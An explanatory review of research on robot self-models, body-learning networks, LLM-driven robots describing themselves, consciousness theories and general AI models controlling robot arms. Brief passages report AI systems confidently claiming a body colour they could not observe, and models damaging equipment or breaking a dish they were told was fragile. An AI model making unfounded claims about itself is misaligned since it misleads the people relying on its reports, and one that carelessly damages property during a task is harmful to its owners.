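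Hu, Lin and Lipson's software also works poorly against cluttered backgrounds. It separates the arm from the background by colour, which works when a dark arm stands in front of a plain surface. Rezvani and colleagues measured the overlap between the detected outline and the true one, calculated as the area they share divided by the area covered by either. In front of leaves, pigeons or ordinary laboratory clutter, the overlap was only 0.15 to 0.25. A network trained to recognise the robot raised it to about 0.7.

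### How the body responds to commands

Models of body shape usually take measured joint angles as input, so they would miss the fault in the worn arm, because the worn gears sit between the command and the joint. A self-model has to take the command as input to capture this fault.

In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) trained a model to predict how a robot with 12 joints will move after a command. The only camera was on the robot, so it could travel with the robot outside the laboratory, unlike a ring of cameras. They say the model learned without prior knowledge of the robot's shape, joints or task. They consider such models key to planning and to detecting and recovering from damage.

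*Neural Jacobian Fields*, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicts how each command moves each part of the body. A Jacobian is a set of numbers that gives how far something moves for a small change in each command:

movement of a point = J × change in the commands

For the worn arm, J is a single number that has fallen from 1 to 0.8. *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (2025) describes a system that estimates J for points all over a robot's body from a single image. Nobody labelled which motor moves which part. The average error in predicted movement was 1.3 pixels for a motorised robot hand and 1.2 pixels for a soft one driven by air. A soft hand has no fixed joint axes, so engineers can't easily model it manually.

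MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* calls the result "a kind of bodily self-awareness". Lipson uses similar language about the Columbia arm, but told Columbia Engineering that the arm's self-awareness was "trivial compared to that of humans". Both experiments are evidence only that the robot has a model of its body.

### Which body is the robot's own

A robot that learns its shape by watching itself may learn the wrong body if someone else is in view. One older solution uses movement to tell the two apart. *Building a robotic self* describes a robot that faces a mirror and predicts what it will see after each action. If the prediction matches the image, the robot probably caused the movement.

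In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used posture instead. They recorded a Unitree G1 with 29 joints from a fixed camera about two metres in front of it, while a person moved around in the same scene. Existing segmentation software outlined the two bodies. The system had to choose the silhouette that matched the robot's joint angles and heading, without ever being given the correct answer.

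The method is a form of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. One network turns the joint angles and heading into a short list of numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette. The similarity s between two lists is high when, as vectors, they point in the same direction. The joint readings should match one silhouette in the image from the same moment but are unlikely to match a silhouette from another moment, when the robot had a different posture. Training therefore raises the similarity between the readings and the image from the same moment, and lowers it for 31 images from other moments.

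Each image contains two silhouettes, so the system also has to decide how much each one counts:

weight of silhouette 1 = exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)]

The number τ controls how strongly the system favours the better match. If the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, a τ of 0.003 gives weights of 97% and 3%, while a τ of 0.3 gives 51% and 49%. Only the robot's silhouette changes in step with its joints. Giving more weight to the person therefore makes the overall match worse, so over many images training shifts the weight to the robot. With τ at 0.3, the two silhouettes count almost equally and accuracy falls from 99.7% to 68.8%.

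Chen, Gao and colleagues trained and tested the system on 25,667 real images of the robot with a person, and separately on 9,000 simulated images of two identical robots. They also gave the images and joint angles to four vision-language models (VLMs). Random guessing would score 50%.

| System | Robot and person (real) | Two identical robots (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (VLM) | 46.9% | 51.3% |
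| LLaVA v1.6 (VLM) | 77.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (VLM) | 43.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (VLM) | 62.9% | 59.4% |
| Contrastive system, both silhouettes weighted equally | 75.1% | 95.8% |
| Contrastive system, full version | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The test with two identical robots is more informative because appearance doesn't distinguish them. LLaVA, for example, did fairly well when the other body was a person but no better than chance when it was another robot.

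Chen, Gao and colleagues conclude that current VLMs can't match joint angles to a visible body, and that a system has to learn this from experience. The low scores support the first claim for the models they tested, although newer versions of GPT and Gemini have since come out. The scores are weak evidence for the second claim, because the VLMs had no training on this task, while the contrastive system trained on thousands of images from the same camera position. A fairer comparison would train a VLM on those images too. Oddly, GPT-5.5 also scored below chance with a robot and a person, who look very different, so the way the researchers posed the question may have contributed to the low score.

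The contrastive system itself learned from recordings. It needed data from the robot's body, but it didn't need to control that body during training.

The simulated test was easier than some real situations would be. Chen, Gao and colleagues paired silhouettes at random from separate recordings, so the two robots usually had different postures. On a production line, two robots might make the same movement at the same time. The system would then have little information to tell them apart, because it is designed to ignore where each body is standing. A brief difference in timing could distinguish them, but the system compares single images and doesn't track movement.

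### From the right silhouette to a model of the whole body

The system then uses the silhouettes it has chosen to train a three-dimensional model of the G1. The model resembles Hu, Lin and Lipson's but takes 36 numbers as input: the 29 joint angles, four numbers for the body's orientation and three for its position. It predicts whether the robot's body occupies a given point in space.

Chen, Gao and colleagues then tested how much the model depends on choosing the right body. They replaced some of the robot's silhouettes with those of the other body and measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines.

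| Correct silhouettes in the training data | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

With the silhouettes the system had chosen itself, the overlap was also 0.902. When a small share of the silhouettes were wrong, the model still had the robot's basic shape but predicted faint "ghost" parts where the other body had been. When half were wrong, it no longer separated the two bodies. The researchers introduced these errors at random, but real mistakes might occur mostly in certain postures, and then even a low overall error rate could spoil the model for those postures.

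In the first physical test, a person put a night-light on a table, and the robot used the model to find angles for the seven joints of its left arm that would bring its hand to the light. It succeeded in 44 of 50 trials (88%, 95% confidence interval about 76–94%). A trial counted as a success if the centre of the hand came within 10 cm of the light, close enough to switch it on. The average distance was 5.1 cm, which would often be too far off for grasping a cup.

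In a harder test, the light was behind a board with a round hole 20 cm across. The planner used the model to check many arm positions, rejected those predicted to make the body hit the board, and joined the rest into a path. The robot reached the light in 10 of 14 trials (71%, with a confidence interval of about 45–88%), which is too few trials to rule out a true success rate below half.

The robot also copied 50 human poses with its whole body, placing parts such as the hands, knees and feet an average of 3.6 cm from their targets. An external support held it up throughout. The model describes only geometry, not mass, force or balance, so it can't predict whether a pose will make the robot fall over. The method also uses a fixed camera, which can't see the G1 once it walks into another room, and the robot's head camera can't see most of its body.

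### When a learned model beats the manufacturer's

Unitree already has an accurate description of the G1's body, but Chen, Gao and colleagues report no trials that use that description for comparison. A learned model is most useful when the manufacturer's description is missing or wrong.

For an undamaged rigid arm, a learned model and the manufacturer's model can be about equally good. Chen and Tan compared them on a real six-joint arm, after calibrating the manufacturer's model. Across 15 poses, the median error in the predicted hand position was 6.4 mm for the learned model and 11.7 mm for the manufacturer's. When the arm had to reach targets without feedback, the manufacturer's model was more accurate, with a median error of 4.8 mm against 6.0 mm on the 12 targets that both models could handle. The learned model also found a solution for two further targets. Feedback from a camera that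 watched a marker on the hand reduced the learned model's median error from 6.2 to 4.3 mm, a larger improvement than switching to the manufacturer's model gave.

After damage, the manufacturer's model is wrong, so a learned one has a clearer advantage. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues unplugged one of their arm's motors, which left the joint stuck at 90 degrees. In another test they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. To diagnose the change, the software searched for the joint angles that would best explain the arm's observed shape. With the unplugged motor, one of these angles stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command. With the stick, the angles matched the commands but the predicted shape still didn't match the observed one, so the body itself must have changed. The model then learned the new body from 50 poses in about eight minutes of training. This diagnosis works only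 if the arm has just one of these two faults.

Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced a straight section of their arm with a bent one and retrained the model on between 10 and 10,000 new images. The predicted shape then matched the real arm again. However, they measured recovery by comparing images, and Chen and Tan's results show that such comparisons are weak evidence that the arm could again put its hand in the right place.

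The plastic stick also resembles a tool, because it changes where the arm ends. An engineer who knows the stick's length can add it to the manufacturer's model. Learning is more useful when a robot picks up a tool that nobody has measured.

A robot can recover from damage without a correct self-model. An algorithm called T-Resilience let a damaged six-legged robot keep its original model and avoid movements that worked differently in the model and in reality. With 25 tests on the real robot, taking about 20 minutes, T-Resilience found better ways of walking after damage than Bongard and colleagues' method. However, it doesn't identify which part is broken, which a repair technician would want to know.

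Columbia Engineering also gives wear as a reason for robots to model themselves, but its experiments tested only sudden changes. A gear that wears down over years is harder to handle because the model doesn't start to fail at any single moment. A humanoid would have to keep updating its model after deployment, which would make the robot harder to oversee.

Soft robots show the need for updates most clearly, because their materials change as soon as they do much work. Some soft actuators last only hours or even minutes. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, built a wrist from six flexible plastic tubes with lattice walls. A network estimates the force on the wrist from the way the tubes bend. The researchers trained it on tubes with different cuts and burns, then selected 30 representative states of damage. After new damage, the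 system looks for the mixture of these states that best fits fresh measurements:

force = a₁ × prediction₁ + a₂ × prediction₂ + … + a₃₀ × prediction₃₀

Updating the model changes only the weights a₁ to a₃₀, so it took a minute of data and 4.5 seconds of computation. In one test, a rigid arm slid the wrist along a curved surface, guided only by the estimated force. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the researchers burned one tube and cut another, the arm lost contact with the surface before the end of the path when it used the old model. With the updated model, the wrist again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials.

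Repairs also make the manufacturer's description wrong. When Avtges and colleagues glued cut tubes back together, some became stiffer than before and others softer, by 6% to 12%. The update also requires known forces to compare with the predictions, either from a separate force sensor or from an object of known weight. A home robot could get these by lifting a standard weight after each repair.

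## Looking for a self inside trained networks and in what robots say about themselves

Researchers can analyse a trained network to find out whether an ordinary policy contains an unplanned self-model. If a language model runs the robot, they can also ask the robot what it is.

### A group of neurons that stays stable

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, start from the idea that a robot's body stays the same while its tasks change. They reason that if one network learns many tasks in the same body, the part of the network that changes least should represent the body. They call this part a "self" but don't claim that it is conscious.

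They trained three simulated robots: a quadruped with eight joints, a hexapod with 18, and an arm. The quadruped and hexapod learned to walk, then to wiggle (turn on the spot), then to bob (hop up and down), and then repeated the cycle. The quadruped completed 50 cycles. Each stage lasted until performance levelled off, and the next began with the same network and a different reward. The arm worked through sets of tasks such as hammering and closing a window. For comparison, other quadrupeds practised a single behaviour for the same number of stages. The researchers also built a real quadruped, but it only replayed joint movements recorded in simulation.

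To find groups of neurons that work together, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues fed every version of the network the same set of robot states and recorded each neuron's activity. They then compared the neurons in pairs:

similarity = | cos(activity of neuron 1, activity of neuron 2) |

The similarity between two neurons is 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion, or in exact opposition, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For the quadruped, the researchers linked every pair of neurons with a similarity of at least 0.7. Neurons connected by a chain of links form a group. The researchers defined the largest group in each layer as the "self" and all the other neurons as the "task" part.

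During retraining, a neuron can take over another's role. The researchers therefore paired each neuron in the old network with one in the new network, choosing the pairs so that their activity matched as closely as possible overall. They then calculated:

persistence = (similarity of activity + similarity of links to other neurons) / 2

change = 100 × (1 − persistence)

Across 916 switches between behaviours in ten training runs, the task part changed by 16.9 percentage points more than the self. The self grew during the early cycles to about 80 of the 150 neurons in the first layer and 30 of the 150 in the second. In the quadrupeds that only walked, the largest group stayed small, and in the first layer it was barely more stable than the rest. The hexapod and the arm showed the same pattern as the quadrupeds that switched behaviours, though the researchers used a different similarity threshold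 for each (0.55 and 0.9).

A stable group of neurons might simply do nothing, so Jhunjhunwala and colleagues ran two tests. In the freezing test, they kept the connections into some neurons fixed while the network learned its next behaviour. The network performed better when they froze self neurons than when they froze an equal number of task neurons, by a median of 1.6% over 594 matched pairs. In the lesion test, they reset up to 40 neurons per layer, which erased what those neurons had learned. Performance was worse after they reset self neurons than after they reset task neurons, by a median of 0.6% over 504 pairs.

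Both differences are in the predicted direction but small. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the direction held in 92.7% of samples for freezing and 91.3% for lesions, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. In a second analysis, which ranked results within each type of switch, the figure was above 99% for both.

### Whether the stable part represents the body

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues write that "the only commonality to every task is the agent itself", but gravity, the flat floor, its friction and the simulator's physics also stayed the same. The researchers left these at their default settings so that nobody could attribute the result to a specially tuned environment. The freezing and lesion tests can't distinguish a group of neurons that encodes the length of the robot's legs from one that encodes how fast things fall, since either would be useful for walking,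 wiggling and bobbing.

The arm strengthens this objection. Its network outputs only four numbers, three to move the hand and one to control the gripper, and the simulator works out what the joints must do. The network therefore needs little information about the arm's body, yet it also developed a stable group.

The method of pairing neurons may also be biased towards large groups. If 80 neurons behave almost identically, each has many possible partners after a switch, while a neuron with an unusual pattern may have only one. Group size could therefore explain some of the 16.9-point gap.

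A better test would change the body and keep the world the same, then do the reverse. For example, researchers could shorten two of the quadruped's legs, let it relearn its behaviours and measure which neurons changed. They could then restore the legs and make the floor slippery.

| What the stable group encodes | New body, same world | Same body, new world |
|---|---|---|
| The body | Changes | Stays stable |
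| The world | Stays stable | Changes |
| Both together | Changes | Changes |

Researchers would need to choose the two changes carefully. Doubling gravity and doubling the robot's mass both double the load on its knees when it stands still, so a network might respond to them similarly. The changes should also be equally disruptive, which researchers could check by measuring how far performance falls before relearning. Otherwise, the group might change more in one condition because that condition was harder.

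*XEWorld* (2026) tests whether world models can predict video of robots that were not in their training data. The models did much worse when the planned movement was given as joint angles than as image data, such as an outline of the robot in each frame. The same angles put different robots in quite different positions, so a model that has learned what the angles mean for one body can't apply this to another. An outline shows where the new body will be. This suggests that world models learn facts about particular bodies, but it doesn't show whether they store those facts separately from facts about the world.

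### Body information in VLAs and WAMs

A more direct way to look for body information is a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to read a quantity from a network's activity:

estimated hand height = w₁ × activity₁ + w₂ × activity₂ + … + b

Researchers fit the numbers w and b on some recordings and test them on others. They report accuracy as R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

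In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) probed four VLAs and could read the position of the robot's hand with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00. This is unsurprising for a model that receives proprioception, because its input already contains the answer. But one of the four, OpenVLA, receives only a camera image and an instruction, so it must have inferred the hand's position from the image.

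*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar result for MolmoBot, a VLA with two parts. The first processes images and instructions, and the second also receives joint angles and produces the actions. Using the first part alone, a probe predicted the hand's position with an R² of 0.92 in simulated houses that were not used to fit the probe.

The same researchers found a trace of the body's limits in the second part. MolmoBot's wrist can turn 172.8 degrees in either direction, leaving a gap of about 14 degrees that it can't cross. As the wrist turned through its full range, the network's activity traced an open arc instead of a circle. The two ends of the arc were far apart, although the wrist is in almost the same position at both. The joint angle the network receives also jumps from one extreme to the other, so the arc doesn't show that the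 network discovered the limit by itself.

They then tested whether MolmoBot uses this information. They altered the network's activity to indicate that the wrist had turned further than it had, and the robot turned its wrist the other way. A single alteration turned the wrist back about a third of a degree for every degree added. When the researchers kept the alteration in place, the wrist turned back by 1.0 to 1.3 times the amount added. The network was correcting an error that existed only in its activity, so it must use its estimate of the wrist's angle to control the wrist.

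This is stronger evidence of body information than the stable group in the quadruped, because it identifies what the network represents and shows that changing that representation changes the robot's behaviour. But it concerns only the body's current position, not the effect of a command, which the worn arm's factory model got wrong.

MolmoBot also keeps no record of its recent actions, so it has to infer its progress on a task from the current situation. When the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching for an object, the share of steps in which the policy commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. In the training demonstrations, the arm probably stopped moving when it was time to grasp, so the policy treated the pause as a cue to close the gripper.

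*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of three WAMs. The researchers changed the gripper's starting position, moved the camera or added noise to the images, then checked whether a flat boundary could separate the network's activity in normal and altered conditions. It could in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but hardly at all in LingBot-VA. The researchers averaged LingBot-VA's activity and reduced it to three dimensions before checking, so the network may still contain the difference in a more complicated form. Even a clear separation shows only that the network responds to an unusual starting position, much as it would respond to a moved camera, and the camera's position isn't a fact about the robot's arm.

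### A mobile robot describes itself

A robot run by a language model can answer questions about itself in words. For *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues in Madrid connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to a small wheeled robot and asked the model what it was. The model received camera images, distances to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, the robot's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, and a summary of its own earlier answers.

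The prompt avoided robotics terms, calling sensors "sources of information". For each set of readings, the model had to state what kind of thing it was, how big it was, how it moved and what surrounded it. Its instructions were to keep its answers consistent with earlier ones and never to answer "unknown".

The robot explored for three and a half minutes. Gemini first described itself as a "static sensing unit", and later as a mobile indoor robot that navigates by itself in a place such as a gym or warehouse. A second copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers from 0 to 5. The average scores were 3.27 for identity, 3.14 for size, 3.37 for movement and 2.59 for surroundings.

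These scores mainly measure whether an answer is plausible. The robot is 541 mm long, 225.5 mm high and 581 mm wide. Gemini's average estimate was 240 mm long, 340 mm high and 340 mm wide. Each dimension was off by 41% to 56%, yet Gemini still scored above 3 for size. A robot that relied on these figures would try to drive through gaps much too narrow for it. Using the same model to write and grade the answers is also a problem, because it may accept its own mistakes.

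Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also removed the inputs one at a time. Without the camera, the identity score fell to 1.66, and Gemini often described itself as a drone hovering in place. Without the summary of earlier answers, scores jumped between 0 and 5. Removing any of the other inputs, including the readings of the robot's own movement, made little difference. The researchers explain that these readings overlap, so the model can make up for a missing one. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that Gemini worked out its identity mostly from the images and its earlier answers.

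Gemini was trained on many descriptions of robots, so "small indoor robot" is a sensible guess when the camera is close to the floor, the view moves smoothly and the readings include distances to obstacles. A person in an office could make the same guess from the same data without being a robot. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues acknowledge that the model starts with vast knowledge of the world, and use this to explain why its idea of what it is seems to shape its idea of how it moves, rather than the reverse.

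The model also could not learn what its commands do, because separate navigation software chose the robot's movements. Researchers could test whether the description depends on having this body by giving Gemini recordings from a different robot and asking the same questions. If it described the other robot as itself just as confidently, its answers would be about the data it received. They could also make one wheel drag and ask Gemini to predict where the next command would take the robot.

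Dellibarda Varela's master's thesis on the project, *Embodied Artificial Cognition* (2025), concluded that such models show "emergent Self-Awareness". The current version of the paper claims only self-recognition. Even that is generous, because the system can name a suitable kind of robot but can't correctly state its own width.

### Claims about a body that the model cannot see

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models describe themselves even without the evidence they need to do so. Each of the eight models controlled a simulated agent that could not see its own body directly. The agent had to find a mirror, use it to work out its body's colour and go to the cube of the same colour. In other runs, there was no mirror, or the instructions stated the wrong colour. The table covers five of the models.

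| Model | Right cube, with mirror | Right cube, no mirror | Claimed a colour, no mirror | Right cube, with mirror and false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 52% | 100% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 76% | 43% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 19% | 38% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 95% | 38% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10% | 0% | 24% | 24% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of about ten percentage points, and newer versions of several of the models have since come out.

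Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with the mirror, so it could use a reflection to learn something about its simulated body and act on it. But without a mirror, it claimed a colour in every run and still chose the right cube about half the time, which Ziliotto and colleagues attribute to guessing or shortcuts. When the instructions gave the wrong colour, it looked in the mirror every time but usually failed. A model's confident description of its body is therefore poor evidence that it has observed its body. The Madrid robot was instructed never to answer "unknown", which made this problem harder to detect.

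### Proposed levels of robot selfhood

Some researchers have proposed scales for robot selfhood. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self Model for Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, define six levels:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| L0 | Reacts to its surroundings and does not distinguish itself from them |
| L1 | Has a fixed model of its body and a short-term memory, and can judge simple collisions |
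| L2 | Adapts to changes and predicts the results of its actions more generally |
| L3 | Understands social roles and other agents' intentions |
| L4 | Remembers its own history and monitors its own thinking |
| L5 | Has a worldview and reasons about ethics |

Jiang and colleagues built and tested a system at L1. By their descriptions, a robot that relearns its body after damage has at least part of L2.

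Today's systems don't develop in the order that a single scale suggests, with each level mastered before the next. A language model can discuss ethics (L5) but fail to judge whether its robot will fit through a door (L1). Dellibarda Varela and colleagues use a five-level scale that the psychologist Philippe Rochat based on the development of young children. They conclude that their robot has reached the first two levels and part of the third, but acknowledge that a scale made for humans may not suit a machine.

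Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024), in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, distinguish a minimal self from an extended one. The minimal self is the sense that a body is one's own and that one causes one's own actions, and it doesn't require the ability to think about oneself. The extended self adds memories, plans and a life story. This division suits robots because researchers can test each part separately. For example, MolmoBot uses information about its wrist but has no memory of its last action. The Madrid robot has a written record of its past answers, although it doesn't choose its own movements.

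### What these findings mean for consciousness

None of these experiments tests whether a robot is conscious. Their relevance to that question depends on which theory of consciousness is right, because the theories disagree about whether a self-model matters.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gives self-models the most important role. In *Being No One* (2003), he argues that nobody has a self in the sense of an inner thing. People experience being someone because the brain contains a model of the whole person and can't recognise it as a model. Metzinger calls such a model "transparent" because people see through it like a clean window. For the model to be conscious, it must also be available to many processes, such as attention and the control of action, and be part of a single picture of the world at the present moment.

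This account doesn't restrict consciousness to living things, and some robots already have parts of what it requires. When researchers changed MolmoBot's estimate of its wrist angle, the policy acted on the false estimate and had no means of treating it as only an estimate. But a thermostat with a faulty sensor acts on false readings in the same way, and few people would call it conscious. Metzinger's transparency is a feature of experience, and a system's inability to treat its data as estimates doesn't show that it has experience. He made a similar distinction in *The Ego Tunnel* (2009), which uses Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's four-legged robot as an example of an unconscious self-model.

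Critics can also ask why a system that met all of Metzinger's conditions would feel anything. No scientific theory of consciousness, including his, has an agreed answer.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They assume for the sake of argument that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and derive 14 indicators of it from several theories of consciousness. The more of these a system has, the stronger a candidate it is. A system has the agency indicator if it learns from feedback and chooses its outputs to pursue goals, especially if it can balance competing goals. It has the embodiment indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control.

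This definition of embodiment doesn't require a physical body. Butlin, Long and colleagues thought AdA, an agent that acts only in simulated worlds, might be a better candidate for embodiment than PaLM-E, a language model that controls real robots. The G1 that plans its contact with walls and balls arguably has both indicators, since it learned from rewards and chooses actions by predicting their effects. Gemini showed neither in the Madrid robot experiment, because its answers didn't affect where the robot went.

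This approach is useful because engineers can check for each indicator, but very simple systems can have some of them. Campbell and colleagues' control scheme for insects, for example, fits the description of embodiment with only a simple filter. Butlin, Long and colleagues can answer that two indicators out of 14 are weak evidence, but that answer also applies to the G1. And if computation is not enough for consciousness, a system could have all 14 without being conscious.

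The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. In *Being You* (2021), he argues that the brain's most basic predictions are about the inside of the body, such as heartbeat and blood chemistry, and serve to keep the body alive. He thinks emotion and the experience of being a self grow out of this regulation, which leads him to suspect that only living things can be conscious. If he is right, a robot that learned a perfect model of its joints and limbs would be no closer to consciousness.

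Every system that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, which supports Seth's view. Robots also differ from animals in the way he considers important. Prescott and colleagues note that roboticists have done little research on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, partly because robots don't breathe or digest. A robot could monitor its battery and temperature, but Seth can reply that it would still not be alive, because it wouldn't constantly rebuild the parts that keep it going, as a living cell does.

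The usual reply is that known conscious beings share many features, including being made of cells and having brains that process information, and the correlation alone can't show which of these matters. Defenders of computation often add a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that do the same job. If the person's behaviour never changes, it is hard to say when consciousness would disappear. Seth can answer that this assumes a neuron's job can be separated from its metabolism, which is the point in dispute.

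Prescott and colleagues expect that self-healing materials and robots that gather their own energy will give machines more internal state to sense. Such robots would answer the objection about interoception, but Seth's objection about life would remain unless they also rebuilt themselves as cells do.

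## How AI models trained without bodies perform on physical tasks

If physical understanding requires a body, models trained on text, images and video should fail at physical tasks. They might fail at nearly all of them because they have never acted, or only at those that require information missing from their training data, such as how hard to grip or where the robot's elbow is. Until the summer of 2026, it was hard to tell which of these predictions was more accurate, because general models failed at almost every task that required them to control a robot's movements directly.

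### General models in control of a robot arm

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude as an assistant to staff who were programming a robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the team with Claude got more done, and faster, than the team without it. A year later, the company was testing models as controllers. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), several language models moved a simulated Franka arm in kitchen scenes adapted from LIBERO. After every movement, the model received camera images and force readings from the gripper, then chose the next movement of the hand. The best model completed 5.5% of tasks, and many completed none. No model ever got a simulated Unitree G1 to stand up from the floor. Models did much better when they could steer an existing policy.

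OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and promoted it mainly for using computers. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* calls the results after five iterations astonishingly good. By December, a Hindustan Times feature was saying that Astra can teach itself to paint the bridge. The demonstration is weak evidence for that, because it comes from one employee's post and has no reported success rate. Painting also suits a slow model, since the canvas doesn't change while the model plans the next stroke.

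Robocurve, an independent evaluator, ran repeated trials in which models used real robot arms to put a block into a bowl. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 5% of attempts and Astra in 95%. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports 19 successes in 20 attempts for Astra and eight in 20 for the newer Fable 5.1. The exact method described in NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives 95% confidence intervals of about 75–100% for Astra and 19–64% for Fable 5.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only two of 20 attempts.

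In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Astra with 40 specialised robot policies on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. Astra received three camera views and the position of each hand, and chose where the hands should go next. Ordinary software worked out the joint movements, with no learned policy in between. Astra completed 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, while the best policy on the public leaderboard completed 19.3%. The older GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same interface, so the interface can't explain Astra's result.

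OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on RoboLab, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). NVIDIA built RoboLab partly because many benchmarks test policies in scenes too similar to their training data. OpenAI's researchers began the year expecting to build robot control on video models such as Sora. After they found that general models could control robots directly, the company merged its robotics team into its other departments. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, so the merger is only modest evidence about which approach is better.

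The strong version of the prediction looks false, although Astra's training data may include some robot recordings. Outside researchers can't inspect that data, and they know only that nobody trained Astra further on robot data for these tests.

### Where general models still fail

The weaker version of the claim fits the evidence better. Astra's results vary widely across RoboDojo's five task categories. DM0.5 is the best specialised policy overall.

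| RoboDojo category | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra arranged number tiles to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised policy reached 5%. But it never inserted tubes into a rack successfully, which the best policy did in 59% of attempts. In one recorded attempt at a tile game, Astra picked the right tile to match its opponent's, but it completed none of its 50 attempts at that game, while the best policy completed 90%.

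Astra's first place depends on the choice of tasks, as Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out. The overall score weights the five categories equally. Without the open-ended instructions, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%.

Astra's ability to handle unfamiliar scenes is harder to dismiss. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) shows it completing a task with a stove and a coffee pot under seven kinds of change, including a moved camera. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often Astra succeeds.

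Results on real robots show a similar pattern. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a group calling itself the Joint Research Team, describes tests on eight robots in which Astra received no demonstrations of the tasks. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials, completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on one mobile robot, and failed all 11 trials of inserting a plug. Eleven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%. Zhang and colleagues also began tests on real hardware but stopped after some of Astra's actions damaged equipment.

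A failed insertion doesn't prove that a model lacks physical knowledge. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results can't separate missing knowledge from poor perception or an awkward interface, and other experiments suggest that all three matter:

- *Perception.* When Astra tried to put a flower into a vase with one arm, the camera on the wrist couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and the flower fell beside it. With two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, and the flower went in.
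- *Interface.* Robocurve gave Astra tools to adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Success at standing three bottles upright rose from five of 10 attempts to all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, according to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.
- *Knowledge of the body.* With a pair of many-jointed hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object. After a person wrote scripts for how the fingers should close, it succeeded in all three.

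The Joint Research Team also varied the form of Astra's commands in simulation. Astra succeeded 18.1% of the time when it gave a direction and distance for the hand, 15.6% when it gave a target position, and 9.7% when it set joint angles. The lower success rate with joint angles fits the earlier finding that vision-language models struggle to match joint angles to a visible body.

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control a simulated G1 humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model did move a box to a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without using its fingers. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a separate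 experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile. Models are improving quickly, though. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 only about three months after the release of the original Astra, which scored 46.

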